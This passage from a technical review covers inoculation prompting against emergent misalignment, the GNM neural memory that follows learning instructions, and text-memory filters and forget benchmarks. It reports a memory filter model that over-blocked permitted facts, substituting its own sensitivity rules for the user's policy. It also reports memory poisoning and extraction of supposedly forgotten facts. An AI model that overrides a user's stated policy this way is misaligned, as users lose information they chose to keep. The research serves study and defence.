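A more serious use is to reduce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, leads it to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it by telling the model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong prompt of this type reduced misaligned answers from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three models with 6.9 billion weights each.

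The usual explanation is that the prompt leaves less to learn. Let $\pi_0(y \mid x, C)$ be the probability that the model, before training, gives response $y$ to question $x$ with prompt $C$. Call the ordinary prompt $C_0$ and the one with the added instruction $C_s$. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures the effect of the instruction as

$$A(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)}{\pi_0(y \mid x, C_0)}.$$

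The initial loss on the response is $-\log \pi_0(y \mid x, C_s)$, which equals the loss under the ordinary prompt minus $A(x,y)$. If the instruction raises the probability of the first Spanish word from 0.1 percent to 50 percent, the loss on that word drops from 6.9 to 0.7. Making Spanish more probable in general would then reduce the training loss only a little further.

Several experiments support this. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, found that prompts that elicit a behaviour more strongly before training suppress it better afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes traits that prompts could barely elicit, which limits what inoculation can do. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish. The line "You are Bob" then worked about as well as the explicit instruction, although a similar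 line about Alice, who writes in capitals, was less effective.

The explanation also accounts for why warnings fail. A warning that a story is false doesn't make the story's words much easier to predict, so the model still has to learn them. Mayne and colleagues found that warnings can also fail to stop a model from learning traits. They trained Qwen3-30B on conversations in which an assistant misbehaves, each introduced by a statement that the model should not respond like this. Qwen3-30B became misaligned about as often as a model trained without the statements, although this did not always happen with other models.

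Conversely, inoculation can work for facts. When Slocum and colleagues put a false account in the prompt of each training conversation and told the model to pretend it was true, the model no longer believed it when tested. Putting the same instruction at the top of ordinary documents helped only partly. In a short follow-up outside their paper, Mayne and colleagues put a paragraph describing the claim in the user's message and excluded that paragraph from the loss. The model then did not believe the claim at all, even though it was still learning to write the complete false document as its reply.

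But while a few words in the prompt are enough to elicit a trait like speaking Spanish, which the model can already do, the prompt must state a new fact to make it predictable. The clinic would have to list the old doses in the training prompts, and if it can list them, it can also delete them from the transcripts.

The standard of success also differs, because a model only has to return to its usual behavior to suppress a trait but must give a particular answer to get a fact right. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* studies a trait that involves facts, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims. Inoculation suppressed the agreement but rarely led the model to give the correct answer.

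Inoculation also does not keep the trait out of the weights. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that inoculated versions of GPT-4.1 misbehaved again under some later prompts, including harmless ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, a 2026 study that used an invented word as the label, even prompts that negated the label often brought the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that this happens more when a prompt puts the model into an internal state similar to its state during training. A clinic could probably tolerate an occasional reply in Spanish, but someone could still extract a patient's private details from the model.

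### Changing the training procedure instead of the text

Because models learn so little from written warnings, Penman leaves the warnings out and instead alters the gradient, the signal that determines how each weight changes. The method, Goggles, uses a separate small network to adjust this signal while the main model trains on a document. Penman first spends about 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors training the small network to make the main model treat what it learns as fiction. The small network then works on documents it has never seen. After training this way, Qwen3-8B called the content fictional about 91 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent after ordinary training with written warnings.

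This is a large improvement, but the goal is different from making the model ignore a document. The trained model can still describe an invented material in detail, and adds that it doesn't exist. Each network also applies a single attitude, such as "this is fiction", to every document it processes, whereas GNM takes a new instruction with each document and doesn't change the model's weights.

A training coefficient offers even less control over content. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, combine the ordinary loss with a second one that demands more confident predictions:

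$$L_{\text{MD}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{std}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{mem}}(\tau).$$

Here $L_{\text{std}}$ is the usual next-token loss. $L_{\text{mem}}$ is the same loss after dividing the model's raw scores for each possible next token by $\tau$, which was 0.1 in the main experiments. When the model doesn't yet rank the right token first, $L_{\text{mem}}$ pushes up to ten times as hard as $L_{\text{std}}$, and the push fades once that token is clearly ahead. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it towards 1 increases the pressure to memorise.

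Zhang and Emami tried six values of $\alpha$ on six models and five question-answering benchmarks. They added 50 questions from each benchmark, with answers, to the training data and held back 950. In all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy on the added questions rose with $\alpha$. It rose by roughly 3 to 38 percentage points over the full range of $\alpha$ (slopes of 0.03 to 0.38), and larger models responded more strongly. Accuracy on the held-back questions stayed about the same.

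The coefficient therefore controls how strongly a model memorises its training text, which is useful for studying memorisation. It cannot select which sentences to memorise, because the same $\alpha$ applies to all of them. A developer could give each sentence its own value, but would first have to sort the sentences, which a learning instruction is supposed to make unnecessary. Even at high $\alpha$, frequent passages remained easier to recall than rare ones, so the model would probably recall an outdated dose that nurses repeated in hundreds of calls more easily than a rare symptom that should send a patient to the doctor.

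## A neural memory that is told what to write

If a network reads a learning instruction together with a document, the instruction can shape the vectors that a neural memory saves. GNM is an attempt to train a network to use instructions this way. Most of its mechanisms come from MemoryLLM, which cannot tell wanted text from unwanted text.

### How MemoryLLM writes and reads

*MEMORYLLM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version, which runs on Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers. Each layer receives a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token and passes a revised vector to the next layer. MemoryLLM gives each layer a pool of 7,680 additional vectors. Together, the pools contain about a billion numbers, roughly one for every seven weights in the network.

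To write a document to memory, the network processes it together with the 256 newest vectors in each layer's pool. It then deletes 256 old vectors at random from each pool and adds the last 256 vectors of that layer's output to the end. This requires no training, so a write takes about as much computation as reading the document once.

Every token in a question can attend to every vector in the pool, as if the pool were earlier text in the prompt. The memory has to be in all the layers to work well. On questions about a Wikipedia passage that the network had just written to memory, accuracy was 39 percent with a pool in every layer and 22 percent with pools in only the last half of the layers. With a pool in a single layer, having the passage in memory made almost no difference to accuracy.

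Random deletion makes the memory fade. Each write removes one vector in thirty, so after $n$ more documents the expected share of a document's vectors that survives is

$$\left(1 - \frac{256}{7680}\right)^n = \left(\frac{29}{30}\right)^n.$$

The formula gives 74 percent after nine more documents and 51 percent after 20. Accuracy fell faster than that, perhaps because a network can't always get an exact answer from a partly deleted fact. Wang and colleagues also tried blending old vectors with new ones instead of deleting any, but this damaged both, and the network could no longer fully recover even the latest document. Random deletion leaves the newest document intact, and after 650,000 writes the network still answered questions about the latest passage as well as it had at the start.

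The deletion ignores content, so one of the clinic's outdated doses is as likely to survive as a warning sign of infection. Training rewards the network for predicting the next part of a text from a memory of the earlier parts, which teaches it to store whatever helps with prediction, not to choose between such facts. When Wang and colleagues wrote false statements from CounterFact to the memory, the share of cases in which MemoryLLM preferred the false answer rose from 15.7 to 98.5 percent. Its score on neighbourhood questions fell from 82.1 to 57.0 percent, which means it often applied the false facts to the wrong subjects.

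*M+* (Wang, Krotov and colleagues, 2025) moved the system to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, and kept the vectors that the earlier version discarded. They go into a long-term store of up to 150,000 vectors per layer, held in the computer's ordinary memory rather than on the graphics processor. When a question comes, a small trained retriever picks 2,560 of these vectors per layer, and the network reads them alongside a pool of 10,240.

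M+ could use passages from more than 160,000 tokens back, compared with under 20,000 for the original MemoryLLM. The store accounts for only part of this gain, because the newer base model, trained on longer documents but without the store, reached about 50,000 tokens on one of the two tests. At 160,000 tokens, the retriever found about 30 percent of the vectors that held the relevant passage, whereas random selection would have found 3 percent.

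### Adding the instruction

GNM starts from the Llama-3 version of MemoryLLM and puts the learning instruction in front of the document. The order is important because each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so the vectors for the document's words can depend on the instruction. Bennett and colleagues write the update as

$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, I_t, D_t),$$

where $D_t$ is the $t$-th document, $I_t$ its instruction and $M_{t-1}$ the memory before it arrived. MemoryLLM is the special case in which the instruction never changes. GNM has no separate component that picks out sentences. $U$ is the same pass through the network as before, followed by the same random overwriting.

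Supplying the instruction does nothing by itself. In the tests on facts, the original MemoryLLM also received the instructions, but it used the facts to ignore almost as often as the facts to learn. The network has to learn what instructions are for, and Bennett and colleagues train it to minimise

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{(q,y) \in Q_t} \log p(y \mid q, M_t).$$

$T$ is the number of documents in a sequence, and $Q_t$ is the set of questions $q$, with their correct answers $y$, that the network must answer after document $t$. The loss $L$ falls when the network gives the correct answers a higher probability. Training adjusts the weights used for both writing to memory and answering, and afterwards only the memory changes.

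The correct answer depends on the instruction, so a network will have a high loss if it stores everything or if it stores nothing.

Training runs in episodes of four documents. For each document, the program picks an instruction at random from those that fit its contents, in one of ten wordings. The network writes the document and instruction to memory, then answers questions about facts it should have learned, facts it should have ignored or refused, and neighbouring facts. The program computes the loss and backpropagates it through the answering step and then through the write just before it. If the network answers that Angola is in Antarctica when it should have ignored the sentence saying so, the correction can change how it reads from memory, how it writes such sentences to memory, or both.

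After each new document in the episode, the questions also cover all the earlier ones. The gradient goes back only through the latest write. So a question about the first document, asked after the third, can teach the network to read older vectors and to write new ones without disturbing them, but it can't improve how the network wrote the first document.

The network could learn the false facts during training and output "Antarctica" whatever is in its memory. To prevent this, Bennett and colleagues also ask about facts from documents that have not yet appeared in the episode, and train the network to give the true answers. It has to keep its original knowledge and override it only when a document and an instruction together require it.

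### Results on facts, formats and preferences

On the fact benchmark, GNM scored 95.8 percent for accuracy, 77.4 percent for selectivity and 81.1 percent for specificity, a harmonic mean of about 84. The original MemoryLLM scored 19.2 percent for selectivity. All the instructions named categories that GNM had never trained on, and the episodes had ten documents instead of four.

The clearest sign that a system follows the instructions is how much more often it uses facts it should learn than facts it should ignore.

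| System | Document's answer given for facts to learn | Document's answer given for facts to ignore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryLLM, not trained on instructions | 81.8 | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| Fine-tuned, all documents in the prompt | 79.1 | 48.5 | 30.6 |
| Fine-tuned, with retrieval | 74.5 | 38.2 | 36.3 |
| GNM | 95.8 | 22.6 | 73.2 |

GNM's lead is large. GNM also uses more of the facts it should learn than any other method, so the lead doesn't come from storing less. Some of the 22.6 percent may be gaps in the network's knowledge rather than leaks.

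In an example from Bennett and colleagues, a document lists seven false facts, including that the Ottoman sultan Selim I was Jewish and that IBM makes Event Viewer, a Windows program. The instruction is to memorise only the facts about religions. GNM followed the instruction, completing a sentence about Selim's religion with "Judaism" and one about the maker of Event Viewer with "Microsoft". The fine-tuned in-context model also answered "Judaism", but it gave "IBM" as the maker.

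GNM adopted the unfamiliar XML formats in 67.4 percent of the replies that should have used them, whereas the two fine-tuned models that read documents in their prompts almost never did. GNM had evidently learned something more general about copying a format than the other two had. The reason is not obvious, since the prompt-based models had the XML in their prompts when they answered and did not need to store it.

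On preferences, GNM had an accuracy of 93.6 percent and a Leak of 6.1 percent. The answers it changed matched an ignored preference about as often as they would by chance. Over six training runs, Leak ranged from 3.7 to 6.1 percent. On average, GNM's Leak was 3.3 points lower than the fine-tuned in-context model's (95 percent confidence interval 2.5 to 4.1), and its accuracy was 1.7 points higher (0.4 to 2.9). These gains are much smaller than those on facts.

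GNM changed nearly a fifth of its answers to questions about ignored preferences, even though the changes did not tend to favour the ignored text. One possible cause is that every write replaces some of the vectors in the pool, so even an irrelevant conversation might change an answer when two options are close. Writing an irrelevant conversation to the pool and repeating the questions would show how many of the changes come from this.

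### Instructions unlike those in training

GNM also had trouble with the 48 instructions, written by GPT-5.1, that combine learning one category with refusing another. It gave the right answer for every fact it should have learned, but its selectivity fell to 51.1 percent, so it used almost half of the facts it should have ignored. This is still twice the selectivity of the fine-tuned retrieval model and far above that of the fine-tuned in-context model. GNM may have partly learned the same shortcut as the in-context model, which is to store everything else when an instruction mentions refusing something. If so, its ability to follow new instructions is narrower than the results on new categories suggest. It handles a new topic in a familiar kind of request much more reliably than a combination of two requests.

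Implied instructions were also harder for GNM. The researchers wrote 30 remarks for this test, none of which mentions memory, names the topic or rules anything out. GNM's accuracy on preferences fell from 93.6 to 84.3 percent, and its Leak doubled to 12.5 percent. Of its changed answers, 48.8 percent now matched an ignored preference. By the same estimate as for the in-context model, the ignored text steered about 6 percent of GNM's answers, up from practically none, compared with 27 percent for the in-context model. GNM was also a little more accurate than the in-context model, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

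Bennett and colleagues also gave GNM the explicit instructions that Llama3-8B had written from such remarks. For this, they stored a single conversation in an otherwise unused memory.

| Instruction, with one conversation in memory | Accuracy | Preserved | Leak | Share of changed answers that leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, written by the researchers | 94.8 | 81.7 | 4.6 | 25.4 |
| Implied by the user's remark | 87.9 | 74.6 | 12.4 | 48.8 |
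| Explicit, written by Llama3-8B | 92.7 | 77.4 | 8.2 | 36.3 |

The machine-written instructions recovered about 70 percent of the lost accuracy and reversed a little over half of the increase in Leak. Instructions written by Qwen3-14B worked nearly as well.

However, GNM's advantage in Leak almost disappeared with the machine-written instructions. The fine-tuned in-context model had a Leak of 9.1 percent with the same instructions, a difference of about six questions out of 646. GNM leaked nearly twice as much with Llama's instructions as with the researchers' own, while the in-context model leaked about the same amount with both. GNM has to act on the instruction before it receives the question, which may make it more sensitive to slightly vague or unusual wording. But its changed answers were still close to chance, and the text steered only about 1 percent of its answers, against 5.3 percent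 for the in-context model, so most of GNM's remaining leaks were probably drift.

### Long streams and computing cost

The fixed pool can't retain documents over a long stream. The formula for random deletion gives any one vector from the first document a chance of about one in 750,000 of surviving a stream of 400 documents. For streams of this length, Bennett and colleagues add a long-term store, modelled on M+, to GNM. The store keeps each document's vectors together. The system compares each question with the stored vectors of every document and feeds the vectors from the best-matching documents back to the network.

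The researchers didn't train the store or the retrieval on their benchmarks. The system still selects by instruction when it writes to memory, but it now also selects by relevance to the question when it reads. As with text retrieval, a failure to fetch a document can look like selectivity, so high selectivity on a long stream is good evidence of following instructions only if accuracy also stays high.

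The store is also large. Each document adds 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers in each of 32 layers, which comes to about 34 million numbers, or 67 megabytes at two bytes per number. For 400 documents that is about 27 gigabytes, whereas the documents themselves would fit in a small text file.

Bennett and colleagues measured computation by counting arithmetic operations. Adding a document to a prompt or a text store takes almost no computation, while adding one to GNM takes one pass through the network. Their comparison system that writes notes needs about six times as much computation as GNM because it generates its notes word by word. GNM saves computation when answering questions, since reading its fixed pool takes the same amount however many documents have been added, whereas a system that keeps all its documents in the prompt must process more text with each one. GNM's initial computation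 is therefore worthwhile when a collection is large or when people ask many questions about it.

Operation counts don't show which system is faster in practice. Wang and colleagues timed the Llama-3.1 version of MemoryLLM, including the time taken to write to memory, and found it slightly slower than the plain model on inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens and faster only at 128,000. M+ was slower than MemoryLLM because of the retrieval. Ten short lists of facts come to perhaps two thousand tokens, so at that scale the reason to use a neural memory has to be selectivity rather than speed.

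### Whether the instruction changes what the network writes

GNM could be selective in two ways. It might use the instruction while writing, so that the memory holds less of the unwanted sentence, or it might store the document and the instruction together and select what to use when it receives a question. The second is possible because the instruction passes through the network with the document and can leave its own vectors in the memory.

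The compressed memory is probably not much of an information bottleneck on Bennett and colleagues' own benchmark, although they call it one. A list of at most eight one-line facts plus a short instruction should usually come to fewer than 256 tokens. MemoryLLM saves the last 256 vectors at every layer, which is enough for a separate vector for each token of such a document. The size of the memory therefore doesn't force the network to leave anything out, and if GNM does leave things out, it must have learned to during training.

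A second version of GNM was trained to test whether training the write step matters. Its gradient passed through the answering step but stopped before the write, so the model could learn how to use its memory, but training never corrected it for writing the wrong thing. This version lost GNM's gains in selectivity and on new formats.

The result shows that GNM needs feedback on its writing. It is also consistent with the performance of the fine-tuned in-context model, which has no write step and does all its selecting when it answers. But it doesn't show that GNM keeps the facts it is told to ignore out of its memory. Feedback on writing could just as well teach the network to store every fact with an internal mark meaning "use" or "don't use", which the answering step uses to select facts. Without that feedback, the marks would never develop and selectivity would collapse in the same way.

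The next experiment looked at the memory vectors directly. Bennett and colleagues made 200 documents with two facts each, a target that the instruction said to learn and a distractor that it said to ignore. For each layer, let $h_{\text{target}}$ and $h_{\text{distractor}}$ be the network's internal vectors for the two facts, and $\bar{m}$ the average of the vectors newly written to memory. The alignment is

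$$A = \bar{m} \cdot \frac{h_{\text{target}} - h_{\text{distractor}}}{\lVert h_{\text{target}} - h_{\text{distractor}} \rVert}.$$

A positive value means the new memory resembles the target more than the distractor. In the ablated model, alignment was close to zero at every layer. In GNM, it became positive in the middle layers and increased towards the end of the network.

So the instruction changes what GNM writes. The same kind of document leaves a memory more similar to whichever fact the instruction singled out, before anyone has asked a question. The alignment doesn't show how much of the distractor remains, because it measures only the difference between the memory's similarity to the target and its similarity to the distractor. Similarities of 10 and 8 give the same difference as 2 and 0, although the memory holds a good deal of the distractor in the first case and none in the second.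 Averaging could also hide a few vectors that clearly contain the distractor among many that do not.

Alignment is also only a correlation with the instruction, so the researchers tested which layers GNM's selectivity depends on. During the write, they replaced one GNM layer at a time with the same layer from the ablated model, then measured accuracy and selectivity. Replacing any of layers 5 to 14 lowered selectivity but had little effect on accuracy.

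This is the strongest of the three experiments. The swap takes place only while GNM is writing, so it shows that something in the writing causes much of the selectivity. The stable accuracy rules out the explanation that a foreign layer breaks the network. With one of these layers replaced, GNM still stores the facts it should learn, but it is worse at keeping the others from affecting its answers.

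Bennett and colleagues suggest that layers 5 to 14 interpret the instruction and that layers 15 to 31 use the result to steer the memory towards the target. This is consistent with the alignment appearing only after layer 14. But the swaps only locate the necessary processing and don't show what it consists of. A more direct test would be to write the same document under two different instructions and copy the output of layers 5 to 14 from the first write into the second. If those layers carry the meaning of the instruction, the second write should make GNM learn the fact selected by the first instruction.

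### Whether someone could still recover an ignored fact

None of these experiments tests whether an ignored fact can be recovered from the memory. There are good reasons to think it often could be.

GNM sometimes does this too, as some of the 22.6 percent of ignored facts for which it gives the document's answer must be real leaks. The researchers' account of the layers also implies that the lower ones store unwanted text. If the network is still processing the instruction in layers 5 to 14, the instruction can hardly have filtered the vectors saved to memory from those layers and the ones below. In a network's lowest layers, a token's vector usually still reflects the word it came from, so the ignored sentence may be quite easy to read there.

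This also suggests that GNM's selectivity doesn't come from writing alone. When it answers, it reads the pools at every layer, including the lower ones. If those still contain "Antarctica", the answering step must have learned to rely on the later layers or to detect that the sentence is off limits. Most likely, the writing step encodes which content is off limits and the answering step uses that information.

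A recovery test would be fairly simple. Researchers could write many documents in which the sentence to ignore places a country in either Antarctica or Asia, then train a small classifier to tell from the memory vectors which continent the sentence named. If the classifier did no better than guessing, whichever layer the vectors came from, that would be good evidence that the network had left the fact out. Researchers could also keep the memory fixed and retrain only the answering step to report ignored facts. Asking questions in other languages, as Lizzo and Heck did with models that had supposedly forgotten something, would be simpler still and need no access to the vectors.

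The answer matters most for private details such as a patient's name or diagnosis. Until someone runs such a test, the clinic should assume that a GNM memory contains whatever the network has processed. It would be safer to remove private details from the transcripts before the network processes them.

### One base model and tidy documents

All of GNM's results come from one base model with 8 billion weights and one memory design. Bennett and colleagues chose MemoryLLM because its code is open and because it writes and reads in separate steps, which makes an instruction easy to insert. Titans and other neural memories update themselves differently, and the method may not transfer to them. A larger base model might interpret implied and combined instructions better, but it might also make the fine-tuned in-context model more selective, so the gap between GNM and the in-context model could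 grow or shrink. The large lead on facts also comes from only one training run per system.

The documents are synthetic and short, and the explicit instructions state plainly which topic to learn. The clinic's transcripts would be far longer. MemoryLLM would have to cut each one into pieces and save 256 vectors per piece, so the memory would then become a bottleneck for wanted and unwanted text alike. M+ gives some idea of how much this could hurt performance. On six sets of questions about longer documents, with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, it scored 32.8 on average, while plain Llama 3.1 scored 35.8. Most of the difference came from two sets that require combining several passages, which is harder when the network writes the pieces to memory one at a time.

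The clinic also wants its agent to learn when nurses call a doctor, a pattern spread over hundreds of calls. GNM has learned single facts, formats, refusals and stated preferences, none of which requires drawing a general rule from many examples while discarding the details.

Information that changes is another problem. In the first version of their paper, Bennett and colleagues mention a brief trial with documents that contradicted one another, in which GNM did poorly. They suspect that MemoryLLM cannot track the order of its updates. A clinic that revises a dose would need the new figure to replace the old one reliably, even when the model had been told to learn both. M+ records the age of each vector in its long-term store, which might help, but the network would still have to learn that newer vectors take precedence.

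The code and trained models are public, so other groups can run the recovery tests and try longer documents without repeating the training.

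## Text memories: rules about storing and later requests to forget

A clinic using GNM could not easily check whether an outdated dose was still in the vectors. Written notes are easier to check because staff can search them. If a note omits the dose and the system discards the transcript, the dose is gone from the memory as well as from the answers. The system can keep unwanted information out of a text memory by applying a rule before it saves anything, or the user can ask it to remove the information later.

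### Writing only what the instruction allows

The note-writing system that Bennett and colleagues compared with GNM applies the learning instruction when it writes a note. An untrained Llama3-8B marks each fact as keep, drop or refuse on a checklist, then copies the facts marked keep word for word into the note. The system saves the note and discards the checklist, document and instruction. If the instruction permits nothing, the note is empty.

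Without the checklist, the model tends to leave out facts it should keep. When the researchers added the checklist while developing the prompt, the share of tested facts that reached the notes rose from 69 to 92 percent.

| System | Document's answer given for facts to learn | Document's answer given for facts to ignore | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, all documents in the prompt | 76.4 | 78.0 | −1.6 |
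| Untrained, all notes in the prompt | 70.0 | 15.3 | 54.7 |
| Untrained, notes fetched by retrieval | 61.4 | 14.9 | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuned, documents fetched by retrieval | 74.5 | 38.2 | 36.3 |
| GNM | 95.8 | 22.6 | 73.2 |

With all its notes in the prompt, the model scored 70.0 percent on accuracy and 84.7 percent on selectivity. With retrieval, it scored 61.4 and 85.1 percent. These selectivity scores are the highest in the comparison, higher than GNM's, and the model had no training on the task. It also separated the two kinds of fact better than either model that the researchers fine-tuned to read documents in its prompt.

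Most of the remaining 15 percent are probably gaps in the model's knowledge rather than leaks. Retrieval failed to fetch some notes, which lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. If unwanted facts in the notes were the main cause, retrieval should also have reduced the 15 percent figure noticeably, but it barely changed. Asking the same questions with no notes would show which explanation is right.

The low accuracy seems to come mostly from how the model uses its notes. With the full documents in its prompt, Llama3-8B gave the document's answer for 76.4 percent of the facts to learn and its original answer for the rest. If 92 percent of the facts reach the notes and the model follows 76.4 percent of those, accuracy should be about 70 percent, which matches the measured result. The 92 percent comes from tuning the prompt, so the close match may be partly luck. But Qwen3-14B followed its documents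 97.4 percent of the time, and if it wrote equally complete notes, the same calculation would give an accuracy of about 90 percent. The researchers used Llama because GNM is also built on a Llama model. That makes the comparison between the two methods fair, but it probably understates how well a written memory would work with a better model.

With notes, the model never adopted a format in the test, although its prompts included worked examples of writing a note about a format and of using it. A lack of examples therefore can't fully explain why untrained models fail at this. Writing notes also takes about six times as much computation as a GNM update.

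### A standing rule about what may be stored

In these tests, every document comes with its own instruction. People who talk to an assistant every day are more likely to want a retention policy, a standing rule about which kinds of information the assistant may store. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a set of ten benchmarks for agent memory from Mozilla and the research institute Mila, includes a test of such rules.

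The test uses 96 sentences, each stating one fact about a user, with eight in each of twelve categories such as health, finance, travel and pets. Each of the twelve policies prohibits one category, as in "Do not retain the user's health information." The researchers test every fact under every policy, which gives 1,152 decisions. Each fact is prohibited under one policy and permitted under the other eleven, so a system cannot do well just by avoiding sensitive subjects. Assigning instructions at random serves the same purpose in the fact benchmark.

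For each policy, the test program offers all 96 facts to the memory and then searches for each one using the fact's own text. No model writes an answer, so the test measures only what the memory kept and can find. Goel and colleagues ran the test only on MilaMem, their own prototype, which saves text as it receives it. They tested MilaMem alone and with a governance layer, a filter in which a language model reads each new entry and decides whether the policy allows it. The other memory systems in their study could not apply such a policy.

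| | MilaMem alone | MilaMem with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited facts stored | 96 of 96 | 15 of 96 |
| Permitted facts stored | 1,056 of 1,056 | 892 of 1,056 |

The filter therefore let through 15.6 percent of the prohibited facts and blocked 15.5 percent of the permitted ones. Goel and colleagues treat 15.6 percent as an upper bound on the share of prohibited facts that a search would find, because their records don't show whether a search found each of the 15 that got through. The true share is probably close to that bound, because the search found all 892 permitted facts that got through.

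Of the 164 permitted facts that the filter wrongly blocked, 162 belonged to five categories: government identity numbers, health, legal matters, finance and credentials. It wrongly blocked none about pets, preferences, education, travel or work. The model seems to have partly replaced the user's rule with its own standard for what is sensitive. Overlap between categories may explain some of the errors, since a passport number might reasonably count as travel information, but it can hardly explain why the filter blocked the average identity fact under nearly eight of the eleven policies that permitted it. The filter was worst at blocking prohibited facts about preferences, letting through three of eight.

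The filter made at least one mistake on every one of the twelve policies. It used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer one might well do better. Real entries would also be harder to filter than these sentences. The filter stores or drops whole entries, so if a transcript mentioned both a dose and a reason to call a doctor, it would have to keep both or drop both. Bennett and colleagues' note-writer avoids this by deciding line by line, and Goel and colleagues suggest extending the filter to remove individual facts.

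The same layer can apply a rule when the agent reads from memory, by withholding a stored entry. Goel and colleagues tested this on 729 tasks in which an agent drafts a message using personal information from memory, some of which the recipient shouldn't see. The rule was to pass on sensitive details only when the task clearly required them. The share of messages that disclosed something inappropriate fell from 57.6 to 31.8 percent, while the share that a judging model rated helpful fell from 74.9 to 70.1 percent.

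Another of their experiments compares filtering at write time with filtering at read time, using 360 cases in which somebody has planted misleading text in the memory. Without a filter, MilaMem's answers were unaffected in 40.0 percent of cases. The figure rose to 85.0 percent with a filter at write time, 82.2 percent with one at read time and 88.6 percent with both. The first two results differ by only ten cases, so neither time is clearly better. The researchers had seen examples from the test when they wrote the rules, so all three filtered results may be slightly too high.

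Either filter could be enough for the clinic's old doses, but a filter at read time is not enough for a patient's diagnosis, because the withheld entry is still on a disk where someone else may find it. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) likewise separates what a memory stores from what an agent uses.

### Asking a memory to forget

Often no one sets a rule before the system stores a piece of information, and the user later makes a forget request, asking the system to remove it. Xie and colleagues built BEMULA, a benchmark for such requests. It contains 50 long conversations between an assistant and an invented user, with 135 forget requests of six types. BEMULA mainly tests memories that persist from one conversation to the next, whereas ICF-Bench tests forgetting within a single prompt.

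| What the user wants removed | Example | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | A medical check-up in December 2024 | 32 |
| Several facts together | A plan to study nursing and a favourite cycling route | 23 |
| A whole category | All financial information | 26 |
| A conclusion the user never stated | How long the user has lived at the current address | 13 |
| A period of time | Everything from around June 2024 | 20 |
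| A fact that has changed | A liking for Thai food, now replaced by Italian | 21 |

A test that checks only whether information has disappeared can pass a memory that never stored it. In Goel and colleagues' deletion test, an agent with no memory at all passed 94 of 100 checks that it no longer revealed a deleted fact. It passed none when the researchers also required it to have held the fact beforehand.

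Xie and colleagues solve this with paired dialogues. Each conversation has a control version that is identical except that small talk replaces the forget request and the assistant's reply to it. The system reads each version separately, starting with an empty memory, and then answers the same questions. It gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it gives the fact in the control version and reports it as unavailable in the version with the request.

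For question $i$, let $z_i$ be 1 if the system responds correctly after the request and 0 otherwise. Let $c_i$ be 1 if it gives the information in the control version. The score for a set of questions $s$ is

$$M(s) = \frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{i \in s} z_i c_i.$$

The benchmark computes such a score for forgetting ($F$), for resisting attempts to extract the forgotten facts ($A$) and for preserving facts that the user did not ask to remove ($P$). A fourth score, relearning ($R$), is the share of new facts of a similar kind that the system can still learn, and it needs no control. The overall score is

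$$\text{Score} = \sqrt{F \cdot A} \times \sqrt{P \cdot R}.$$

If any of the four is zero, the whole score is zero, so a memory that deletes everything does as badly as one that deletes nothing. For example, the memory system LangMem, running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, scored 40.6 percent for forgetting, 35.7 for extraction, 74.0 for preservation and 89.5 for relearning. Its overall score is therefore

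$$\sqrt{0.406 \times 0.357} \times \sqrt{0.740 \times 0.895} \approx 0.381 \times 0.814 \approx 0.31.$$

This was the best result in the study, which tested six memory systems and a model that keeps the full conversation in its prompt. The table gives the results with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in percent. The first column of figures shows how often a system could answer questions about the target facts when nobody had asked it to forget them.

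| System | Answered without a request | Forgetting | Preservation | Extraction resisted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation in the prompt | 75.0 | 53.6 | 46.0 | 32.9 | 28.5 |
| Plain retrieval | 72.8 | 12.5 | 64.7 | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| LangMem | 92.0 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 35.7 | 31.0 |
| Mem0 | 87.9 | 17.0 | 86.7 | 12.6 | 11.5 |
| A-MEM | 73.2 | 29.5 | 54.0 | 21.2 | 17.7 |
| LightMem | 94.6 | 12.9 | 94.0 | 10.4 | 10.2 |
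| SimpleMem | 90.6 | 17.9 | 84.7 | 20.0 | 16.5 |

No system fully satisfied more than two of the 135 requests (1.5 percent), and most satisfied none. This measure is very strict, because a system passes only if it correctly answers every question about the request and all three questions about unrelated facts in the same conversation, about 15 questions on average. A system that got each one right 90 percent of the time, independently, would still pass only about a fifth of requests. The separate scores are a better guide to how far the systems fell short, but they are also poor.

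The forgetting score overstates how well the weakest systems forget, because it includes replacement requests, where a system can answer correctly by giving the new value without removing the old one. With the two stronger models, every memory system got at least 61.9 percent of these questions right. That is 13 out of 21, which suggests one question per replacement request. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Mem0's forgetting score was 8.5 percent, or 19 correct answers out of 224. At least 13 of those would then be replacements, leaving at most six cases in about 200 where Mem0 withheld information it previously had.

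In the extraction test, an attempt counts as resisted only if it obtained the fact in the control version and failed after the request to forget. The highest score for any system and model was 35.7 percent, and the lowest was 4.7 percent. Xie and colleagues conclude that even the best system revealed the fact in about two thirds of attempts. That somewhat overstates the problem, because some attempts may have failed in both versions, which also lowers the score. Still, the memory with the lowest score could answer 89.7 percent of ordinary questions about the same facts, and the two figures together leave little doubt that most of the information was available.

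### Why the requests failed

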